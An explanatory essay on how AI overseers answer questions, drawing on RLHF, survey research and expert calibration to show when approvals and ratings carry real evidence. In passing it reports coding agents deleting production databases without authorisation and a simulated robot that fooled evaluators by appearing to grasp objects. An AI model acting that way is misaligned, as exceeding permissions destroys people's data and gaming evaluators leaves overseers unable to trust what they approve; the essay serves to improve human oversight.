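# Asking human overseers questions they can answer reliably

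## What makes a question answerable by the person who is asked?

People supervise artificial intelligence largely by answering questions. Contractors say which of two chatbot replies is better, and developers train the chatbot on their answers. A programmer tells a coding agent whether it may run a command. An overseer is anyone whose answers are used to train, evaluate, correct or authorise an AI system. A query is any request to that person for a judgment, a preference, a fact or a permission. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, complain that AI researchers have worked hard on processing such answers and much less on whether the answers contain what everyone assumes they do.

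Suppose the owner of a small online shop has no programmer and uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself, to look after the website. The agent is moving the customer database to a new system and has written a migration script, a short program that will copy the old records into the new format. Before running it, the agent asks the owner, "Is this migration script safe?" The owner can open the script but cannot read code. The agent has done fine so far and the owner has a shop to run, so the owner types yes.

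That yes is very weak evidence that the script is safe. Suppose, to use invented figures, that nine such scripts in ten are safe, and that the owner says yes to 95% of the safe ones and 93% of the dangerous ones, because the two look much alike to someone who does not read code. By Bayes' rule, a yes multiplies the odds of safety by 95/93, from 9 to 1 to about 9.2 to 1, so the probability that the script is safe rises from 90% to 90.2%. A yes from a database engineer who approves 95% of safe scripts but only 20% of dangerous ones would raise it to nearly 98%. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so how firmly the owner says yes makes no difference unless the firmness varies with the danger.

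Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on all changes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage at a rental management platform. Neither account attributes the damage to a badly posed question, and the Replit agent acted without authorisation, but both show the kind of damage that could follow from an approval that provides no real check.

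### Competence

Whether someone can answer a question correctly depends on the person, the kind of question and the conditions together. An owner who can't judge the script is therefore not an incompetent overseer in general. The same owner could say at once which orders must not go missing this week, and an agent might do better to ask about that. The engineer could judge the script given an hour and a copy of the data, but on a phone in a taxi might do little better than the owner.

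Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists several reasons why people fail to answer questions correctly. They have biases, and they lack knowledge. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law. Some questions take more thinking than a person can do in the time available, and the right answer to others depends on the customs of a particular community. Time and attention deserve more weight than they usually get. Zhou, Xi and colleagues' *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes people who commission software from an AI as weak supervisors, partly because spelling out exactly what they want takes more effort than they can spare.

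Experts run into this too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If that is right, much of the inability to judge code at the leading laboratories comes from workload, and the same people could judge the code if they had less of it to review.

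The person asked must also care about the matter. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters have no preference about a chatbot's routine greeting, yet they must still enter a rating.

### Facts, wants and permissions

The question put to the shop owner combines three requests. Whether every record will arrive intact is a question of fact. But "safe" here means safe enough, and how much downtime or loss is acceptable depends on the owner's priorities. An hour offline may do far more harm in December than in February. Because the agent is waiting for an answer before it proceeds, a yes also gives it permission.

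Questions of fact, questions about what the overseer wants, and requests for permission call for different things from the overseer. A factual question has the same answer whoever replies, so the overseer's reply can, at least in principle, be checked. Nobody has better standing than the overseer to say what the overseer wants, though people may form a preference only while answering, or may lack a fact and ask for something that defeats their own purpose. Granting permission is an act, so it can't be wrong in the way a sum can. If the owner says "go ahead", the agent has permission, however little the owner understood, but the protection that approval was meant to provide is lost. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which is slightly too strong, since approval may still settle who is responsible for the damage. Its value as a safeguard is about what the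 earlier arithmetic gave.

Most real questions mix facts with values. Irving and Askell observe that even "better or worse", a staple question in AI training, has both factual and value-laden parts. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* gives an older example of the difficulty, in which a business owner knows roughly what a contract should achieve but little contract law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter expects that an owner trained in law would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. The software tool that Zhou and colleagues built sensibly lets users reply that they don't care or that they don't know, which distinguishes having no preference from not understanding.

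People may also give permission requests a different kind of attention than they give plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject an agent's proposed plan far more often than a request to take a single action. This may be because a plan involves what users want, which they have views about. It may also be because most single actions are harmless and should be approved. Rejection rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

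### How answers become training

Overseers of a working agent mostly grant permissions and clear up ambiguities, and the agent acts on their replies at once. Training uses a wider range of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons and rankings, verdicts and scores on single items, corrections, comments in ordinary language and emergency stops. Developers infer a general standard from this feedback and apply it to outputs no overseer will see.

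The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its steps:

1. Developers train a language model to imitate good replies that people have written.
2. Overseers make pairwise comparisons: they see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts these picks by giving every reply a score.
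4. They train the language model further to produce replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that people can train a system in very little time by comparing short clips of its behaviour. Contractors compared pairs of clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. About an hour of such answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which almost anybody can recognise. The contractors could also mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.

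What connects scores to choices is a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so comparing two bad replies provides information about which is less bad, but not about whether either is good enough.

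The formula assumes that a true preference exists and treats every departure from it as random noise. Mistakes are common when two replies are close in quality and rare when they are far apart, but the overseer is always more likely to choose the better reply, so the mistakes average out over enough answers. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however obvious the difference. Later versions multiply the score difference by a coefficient β for each overseer's reliability, where zero means answering at random. Liu and colleagues note that one number per person is still crude, because the same annotator can be much more reliable on some prompts than on others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that the right coefficient also depends on the type of feedback requested,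 and that overestimating people's rationality can have dire effects on what the system learns.

All these refinements still treat the overseer's mistakes as random. Suppose instead that 80% of overseers prefer a fluent wrong reply to a clumsy right one. The formula fits their answers by giving the wrong reply a lead of about 1.4, the natural logarithm of 80/20. Ten thousand more answers from the same people will only make that figure more precise. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), whose title refers to this noise model, describes efforts to represent systematic mistakes, such as giving too much weight to whatever one saw last.

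It is less clear how much harm a wrong model of the overseer does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which studies learning from demonstrations, proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce large errors in the learned reward. This worst case is not typical, though. The paper also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, and in its experiments better models of people consistently gave better rewards.

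### Consistent and wrong

Random and systematic error correspond to the distinction in measurement between reliability and validity. An overseer is reliable if they give the same answer when asked again, and an answer is valid if it tracks what the question is about. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and who can therefore be reliable without giving valid answers. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot after a death in the family. This rater picks the reply with the most facts about probate, and picks it again a month later. If the developers meant "helpful" as emotionally supportive, or as something the user can act on, the rater has expressed a genuine preference but answered a different question.

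Asking the same question twice will not catch this rater. Repetition exposes people whose answers vary, some of whom hold no opinion at all (survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes), but giving the same answer twice is very little evidence that the answer is reliable. The resulting errors can also go unnoticed at later stages. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators fail to notice when someone swaps their stated preference for the opposite one, and that reward models learn the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard metrics.

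Ghafouri and colleagues accept the noise model as a fair approximation when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions, but judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support often do not.

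### Training for approval

Further training enlarges an overseer's systematic errors, because the language model's outputs shift toward whatever scores well, including flaws that overseers mistake for quality. Suppose one reply in a hundred is wrong in a way that impresses people more than a correct reply does. Such replies would do little harm in a random sample, but if a training process generates a thousand replies and reinforces the highest-scoring, it will reinforce these errors.

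OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. Researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge videos of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. They were fooled because they couldn't judge depth from the video, not because they saw poorly or misunderstood grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, so the same people could answer the same question with better evidence.

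This can happen without any intention to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human judgments may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. The penalty in step 4 limits how far the model can drift toward the reward model's weak spots. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the system from exploiting flaws in the learned reward. But new comparisons correct only the flaws that overseers can see. The robot's evaluators could have kept approving that hand as long as the video looked the same.

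### Supervising work one could not do

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. It is hard to study because nobody can tell whether the supervision succeeded if nobody can judge the work. Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts must get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. Her leading example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that had learned a great deal of both medical knowledge and what people say about medicine on the internet.

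Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that used known correct answers in place of the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often call for specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions, each about a story of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with a chat model to consult and another 100 alone.

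| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts (MMLU) or untimed readers (QuALITY) | 90% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, even though the model was often wrong. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic, and on QuALITY they asked it for quotations they could look up in the story. The QuALITY column also shows how much competence depends on conditions. Readers with unlimited time score 93.5%, while careful adults limited to five minutes score 48.6%, where guessing would give 25%. The two groups were different people, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to that. Competence also varies between individuals. One participant in each task did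 so well alone (84% and 89%) that the researchers dropped both from the results because they no longer counted as non-experts.

The experiment provides only modest evidence about oversight. Eight people remained, the model was weak by present standards, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer of a superior system would not. The field has advanced less since then than one might expect. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production.

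With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only 18 points. Even when their pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims from the model because the claims sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to check them.

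## What do people do when they are asked something they cannot answer?

Many people answer anyway. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third took a side, according to Psych Web's *Other problems with polls*, and up to 10% still did so when the researchers offered "no opinion" as a choice. When the polling firm YouGov later repeated the exercise in Britain, 18% offered a view, as Jonathan Jones reported in *The Spectator*, and men were twice as likely to do so as women.

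Researchers find invented topics useful because nobody can know anything about them, so the only correct answer is "I don't know". Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight organisations were real, such as Greenpeace, and six were invented. Half the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The other half could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them this.

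| Invented organisation | Gave an opinion, no "don't know" option | Gave an opinion, "don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | 39% | 8% |

People gave opinions most readily when the name hinted at what the institution did. An Environmental Court presumably protects the environment, while the name "Herbert Schmaar Foundation" doesn't suggest any particular purpose. The opinions also leaned one way, with about 80% of those who rated the Environmental Court without a "don't know" option rating it positively. A reward model trained on such answers would score having the court well above not having it, although nobody who answered knew anything about it.

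### Four steps, four ways to fail

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe four steps in answering a question about one's attitudes. The respondent works out what the question is about, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits that judgment to the available answers. Tourangeau and Rasinski later developed this account with Lance Rips into a general theory of how people answer surveys.

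The shop owner whose AI agent asks whether a migration script is safe can go wrong at every step of answering. The owner may take "safe" to mean "free of viruses" and so answer a different question. The owner never learned how database migrations fail, and can recall only several weeks in which the agent caused no trouble, so ends up judging the agent instead of the script. Even an owner who remembers once hearing that date formats can cause problems has no idea how much weight to give this. Finally, the owner may think "probably, I suppose", but the interface accepts only yes or no, so the answer doesn't record the doubt.

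The agent receives the same "yes" whichever step went wrong. A clearer definition of "safe" would help the person understand the question, and a wider choice of answers would help them report what they think, but trying harder would not help them recall something they never knew.

### Unstable opinions on real issues

Older evidence comes from questions about real political issues, which avoid the objection that a made-up law is a trick. People expect an interviewer to ask about real things, and some may assume that they have heard of the act and forgotten it. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 how often the same Americans changed their answers across interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered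 by tossing a coin.

Careless interviewing can't explain why people's answers changed, because the same people's party loyalties were far more stable than their views on any policy. The least stable answers were about what government and private business should each do in fields such as housing. Converse thought sophisticated observers would call this the most ideological question of the set, and he suspected that many respondents had never thought about it. By contrast, he estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would keep their positions over two years, though he inferred this from how well their answers matched their votes, not from repeated interviews.

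Converse found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds over the years, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well, because more time had passed in which to change. He concluded that on each issue some respondents held a firm opinion that never changed and the rest answered at random each time. If three people in ten have firm opinions and the other seven answer at random between two sides, then the three plus half of the seven, or 6.5 in ten, will take the same side twice, which matches Converse's figure of thirteen in twenty. On this account, most answers to a typical question were non-attitudes, and more than half of the people who took the same side twice (3.5 of the 6.5) were guessing both times.

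Under the two-group model, people who switched sides between the first two interviews must all belong to the random group, so their second answer should not help predict their third. Converse tested this on the housing question. Later researchers have mostly doubted that people divide so cleanly into those with firm opinions and those who answer at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. Someone may believe both that taxes are too high and that schools need money, and answer a spending question according to which thought comes up first. Such a person's answers change from one interview to the next, but averaging several of them would still show which way the person leans. Ghafouri and colleagues also find inconsistent answers among people who rate chatbots.

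### Coin tosses or clues

When people don't know the answer, they may guess at random or follow clues that everyone sees. The difference matters a great deal for training an AI system, because only random errors average out.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser argued in 1980 that people asked about something unfamiliar use clues in the question to make an educated guess about what it is, then give a sincere opinion of what they guessed. They had asked about an Agricultural Trade Act that practically no respondent could have known. Nearly two-thirds of those who gave an opinion supported it, whereas random answers should have split evenly. Most of the 35 people whose remarks the interviewers recorded seemed to be working out aloud what the act might be.

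Andersen and colleagues object that a lopsided result doesn't prove careful thought, since a habit of agreeing would also produce one. They timed their respondents, who took about three seconds per invented organisation. Opinions about things that did not exist came disproportionately from quick answers and from people who usually answered quickly. A person who was one second slower on average was three or four percentage points less likely to give such an opinion. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people do pick up a clue from the name, but almost automatically. The timing evidence is weaker than the evidence from the names, because very few people answered slowly, and some of those may just have been looking for a way to skip the question.

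Clues in a question also sway answers about real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* reports experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an American security law that the public knew little about, in which simple changes in wording greatly changed the opinions people reported. An overseer comparing two answers to a tax law question is in much the same position, because they can notice length, confident tone and neat formatting even when they don't understand the law.

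### Good enough answers

The psychologist Jon Krosnick gave the most influential account of why people take such shortcuts. An accurate answer takes work at each of the four steps, so many respondents settle for an acceptable one. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly and stop at the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment, and choose whatever looks easy to defend or pick at random.

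According to Krosnick, respondents are more likely to satisfice when a question is hard and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it. Motivation falls as a questionnaire goes on, so a rater who judges the tenth pair of chatbot replies carefully may judge the two-hundredth only by length.

Satisficing has recognisable signs. People agree with whatever statement they are shown, choose the first acceptable option in a list, or favour keeping things as they are. When asked to rate several things on one scale, they give them all much the same score. A rater who gives every reply four out of five for accuracy, tone and completeness may be satisficing, although some replies deserve those scores. People are especially likely to agree when an agent asks for permission, because the agent has already proposed the action and saying yes ends the interruption.

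Satisficing and ignorance can produce the same answer, but they are different problems. A database engineer who approves a script without opening it is satisficing, because she could judge it but doesn't try. A shop owner who knows nothing about databases could study the script all afternoon and be no better able to judge it. This difference underlies a long dispute over whether to let people answer "don't know".

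### The dispute over "don't know"

In experiments, Schuman and Presser asked different people the same question with or without a filter, which is an explicit way to report having no opinion. A mild filter lists "no opinion" among the answers, and a stronger one first asks whether the person has an opinion on the matter. Both reduce the number of people who take a side, but the stronger one does so more. According to Elkjær and Wlezien's *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Schuman and Presser found a large group of "floaters", who give an opinion when there is no filter and decline when there is one, though they called their own understanding of these people "rudimentary".

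If a person withdraws an opinion when given an easy way to do so, they probably had little basis for it. This is certain for invented topics, so every opinion that a filter removed from Bishop's results had no basis. Results on real topics are harder to interpret, because a filter also lets people who have an opinion avoid working out what it is.

In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments from household surveys to test whether offering a "don't know" option removes mainly empty answers. If it did, the remaining answers should have been better, for example more consistent over time, but they were not. The option was also most popular late in the survey and among people making little effort, as one would expect if they used it as an excuse not to answer. Many survey organisations therefore stopped offering it.

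Elkjær and Wlezien revisited the question in an online experiment that asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. All were told they could skip questions, and half could also choose "don't know". The half without that option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while the other half skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. Permission to skip was therefore almost useless as a way to report ignorance, although the German respondents skipped more often, perhaps because some of the invented names meant nothing to them.

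Use of the option reached 38.5% on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax, compared with roughly 6% to 13% on the other issues. Offering it raised the rate of non-answers by more than 20 percentage points among people who knew least about politics and by about 10 points among those who knew most. After one participant first answered "don't know" on the estate tax, the researchers pressed for a view, and the participant wrote to them that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

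The results for the overall balance of opinion support Krosnick's side fairly well. Across the eight issues, the option moved the result by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. But it made a larger difference among poorly informed respondents when they were asked whether to keep the estate tax. Without the option they split almost evenly, and with it only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The option hardly changed the result among the best-informed respondents on this question. Elkjær and Wlezien think it removed random guesses, which pull any result toward 50–50. However, the pattern did not appear on three of the eight issues, so random guessing cannot fully explain the results.

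The experiment also casts doubt on forcing an answer and then asking how sure the person is, as a substitute for offering a "don't know" option. On the estate tax, 79% of those who took a side said they were fairly or extremely sure. Since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, roughly 38% of the group without a "don't know" option would have chosen it if offered. Too few people said they were unsure to account for all of them, so some who would have chosen "don't know" must have said they were at least fairly sure of their answer.

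### When to offer the option

Both sides describe real drawbacks, and an example with invented figures shows how they compare. Suppose 100 overseers compare a correct reply with a wrong one. Forty can judge the matter and are right 90% of the time, and the other sixty cannot judge it. If the sixty guess at random, 66 overseers (36 plus 30) pick the correct reply, and the majority is right. But if the wrong reply is more fluent and four-fifths of the sixty choose it, only 48 overseers (36 plus 12) pick the correct one, and the majority is wrong.

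Suppose the overseers also have a "can't tell" option, and all sixty uninformed overseers take it, along with half of the competent ones, out of laziness. Twenty answers remain, of which 18 are correct. Losing twenty good judgments is the waste Krosnick warned about, but it is still much better than training a model on the majority's wrong answer. The case for the option is weaker when the uninformed guess at random, and weaker again when nearly everyone is competent.

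For questions of fact, whether to offer a "can't tell" option depends on why an overseer might fail to answer. A rater without medical training who is asked whether two drugs interact dangerously should be able to decline, because a guess adds nothing and a pharmacist can supply the fact. But almost anyone could check whether a summary matches a two-page letter by reading the letter, so "can't tell" may only mean that the rater didn't read it. In that case, it makes sense to leave the option out or require raters who choose it to give a reason.

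Krosnick's evidence applies most directly to questions about what people want, because his surveys measured attitudes. Forcing a choice loses little on familiar matters, such as which of two holiday plans someone would enjoy more, and may prompt useful thought. Unfamiliar policies are more like the estate tax. In either case, the form needs separate answers for "about equal" and "can't tell".

When an agent asks for permission, an owner who lazily answers yes may lose the customer database, whereas a lazy "can't tell" only delays the work. This is a good reason for an approval screen to offer "can't tell" even if people overuse it, provided that the agent does not treat it as consent.

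### Paying people to admit ignorance

A "don't know" option does little good if people lose money by using it. Online workers who label data for AI usually earn more the more questions they answer, so guessing pays better than choosing "don't know". Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that gives workers a financial incentive to skip exactly the questions they are not sure enough about.

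The requester hides some questions with known answers among the rest and bases the pay on these alone. The worker doesn't know which they are. The requester also chooses a threshold T, the level of confidence above which an answer is worth having. Pay begins at a small amount, and each of the hidden questions multiplies it:

- a correct answer multiplies the pay by 1/T;
- a skip multiplies it by 1, and so leaves it unchanged;
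- a wrong answer multiplies it by 0, and so cancels everything.

When the confidence threshold T is one half, a correct answer doubles the pay, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping leaves it unchanged. In Shah and Zhou's example, pay starts at 10 cents and there are three hidden questions, so a worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents. A worker who is 60% sure of an answer can expect it to multiply the pay by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and so should answer. At 40% sure, the expected factor is 0.8, and the worker should skip. In general, the expected factor is the worker's confidence divided by T, which exceeds 1 exactly when the confidence exceeds T.

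A threshold of one half suits questions with more than two possible answers. It doesn't work for pairwise comparisons, because workers always think the option they favour is at least 50% likely to be right, so the requester needs a higher threshold. With T at 0.75, a correct answer multiplies the pay by 4/3. For a worker who is 60% sure, answering would multiply the pay by 0.8 on average, so the worker should skip the question.

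Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, since someone who is 90% sure of each of the three answers would earn 58 cents on average but have more than a one-in-four chance of earning nothing. But Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule can both reward honest skipping and meet a modest condition they call "no free lunch": a worker whose every attempted answer to the hidden questions is wrong gets the minimum pay.

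The proof uses the fact that a worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping. If the minimum pay is zero, someone who gets one hidden question wrong and skips the others earns nothing, by the condition. If that worker instead attempts one of the skipped questions with confidence T, the expected pay must still be zero. Since pay can't be negative, it must be zero whether the new answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for each skipped question shows that a single mistake always reduces the pay to zero. A right answer must therefore pay 1/T times as much as a skip to keep the worker indifferent, which gives the multiplication rule.

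Adding up points instead of multiplying them would also reward honest skipping, but it would pay more to people who guess without reading the questions. Someone who guessed at random on three hidden two-option questions would expect 40 of the 80 cents under addition, compared with 10 under multiplication. Shah and Zhou also show that the requester has to pay something to a worker who skips everything, because otherwise a worker who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing.

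They tried the scheme on the labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, in nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the new rule, and 35 used a version in which they also stated how confident they were. The workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes based on their answers were also usually more accurate, often with half the errors or fewer, even though each worker answered fewer questions. The cost was about the same or lower.

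Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary because workers who see an unusual payment rule only once, for small sums, may not fully understand it. The experiments also compared the ordinary form with one that added both a skip option and the new payment rule, so we can't tell what effect a plain "I'm not sure" button would have had alone.

The scheme needs questions with known answers, so it cannot be used for matters of taste or work that nobody can yet check. More seriously, it depends on workers knowing how sure they should be. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that precise self-knowledge is an idealisation, but their results barely changed in simulations where workers' confidence was off by a random amount. However, random misjudgments partly cancel out, unlike overconfidence. A worker who feels 80% sure but is right only 40% of the time expects each answer to multiply the pay by 1.6, when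 on average it multiplies it by 0.8. This worker will keep answering in good faith, and a wrong but persuasive reply produces this kind of confidence.

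## How can a designer find out what an overseer is able to judge?

Experience and confidence are the easiest things to learn about an overseer, but neither shows that the person can judge the matter at hand. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains why. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of professionals such as fire commanders, came from opposing schools of psychology, but they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

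Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and they soon find out whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet both, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor often predicted that patients were about to develop typhoid, but he checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

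Skill in one task may not carry over to another, even within a profession. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be poor at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer who reviews code all day quickly learns whether it runs, but may not find out for years that it had a security hole.

An overseer's confidence is a poor guide to what they can judge, because it depends largely on whether the available information fits together, even if that information is flimsy. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman felt sure he could predict which candidates would make good officers. Figures from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Weather forecasters and engineers are exceptions, in that they usually refuse questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback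 and direct consequences for mistakes.

### Fifteen practitioners and fifty experiments

Website owners often run A/B tests, in which they show each of two versions of a page to a random share of visitors and count which sells more. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to look at both versions and say which had won. Each saw 50 tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident.

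An A/B test ends with a result, so these people had received feedback. The more likely problem is that the results follow no pattern they could learn. Dooskin tried to predict winners from how often the same type of change had won in other tests, and also did no better than chance.

This result calls for caution, partly because Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and a poor human score makes its product look better. Dooskin declares this conflict of interest in the paper. All 50 tests came from the case library of a single agency, which chose what to include. The new version had won 76% of the decided tests in that library, but Dooskin used 25 wins for the new version and 25 for the old. This balance stops anyone from scoring well by always picking the redesign. It also means that the redesign had lost in half the tests, presumably against its designers'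 expectations, so the set was probably harder than everyday work. With only 50 tests, the practitioners' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 38% to nearly 60%. However, practitioners also predicted poorly in an older survey. Over 200 of them predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for getting six right, and they averaged 2.3 correct.

The practitioners agreed with one another much more than with the results. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.53 between pairs of practitioners and was −0.03 between their answers and the real winners. A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right. If ρ is the correlation between people's answers, then n people provide about as much information as

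n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. Here ρ was 0.54, so the 15 practitioners were worth about 1.8. A designer who took their agreement as a sign of competence would have been badly wrong.

### Questions with known answers

It is better to test people on questions whose answers the designer already knows. Shah and Zhou hid such questions among the rest to decide workers' pay, and the same questions can measure competence. Suppose a designer shows the shop owner 40 migration scripts, 20 of which an engineer has made dangerous, and counts how many safe and how many dangerous scripts the owner approves. The ratio of the two approval rates determines how strongly an approval indicates that a script is safe. The set must include dangerous scripts, because an owner who approves everything would get a perfect score on safe ones. It must also be fairly large. If someone gets 15 out of 20 right,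 the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 51% to 91%, while 75 out of 100 narrows it to between 65% and 83%.

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, applies this idea to experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The analyst adds seed questions, which come from the experts' field and have answers that the analyst knows or soon will. For every question, the expert gives three numbers, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 5% chance of exceeding the highest. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the analyst turns these numbers into two scores.

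The calibration score measures whether the expert's probabilities match what happens. The three numbers create four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. For M seed questions, the analyst computes

2M × Σ s ln(s / p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals. The result is zero if the shares match perfectly, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions the highest possible score is 0.83, because ten answers can't divide exactly into those percentages. If the truth falls outside an expert's range six times in ten, three times on each side, and the other four answers split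 evenly around the middle, the score is about 0.002.

Small differences in this score mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts whose answers differ only in that one got four middle estimates exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because of how the method counts answers that fall on a boundary.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with treating every value as equally likely. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 to a question about a percentage scores zero, because those answers are what you'd get by treating every percentage as equally likely. The model weights each expert by the product of the two scores, usually giving no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. Calibration affects the weights most, because the best and worst calibration scores within one study generally differ by a factor of at least ten thousand.

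Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies that used the model. Only 133 of the 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistical tests. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. The researchers shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, and the real panel's average calibration beat at least 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

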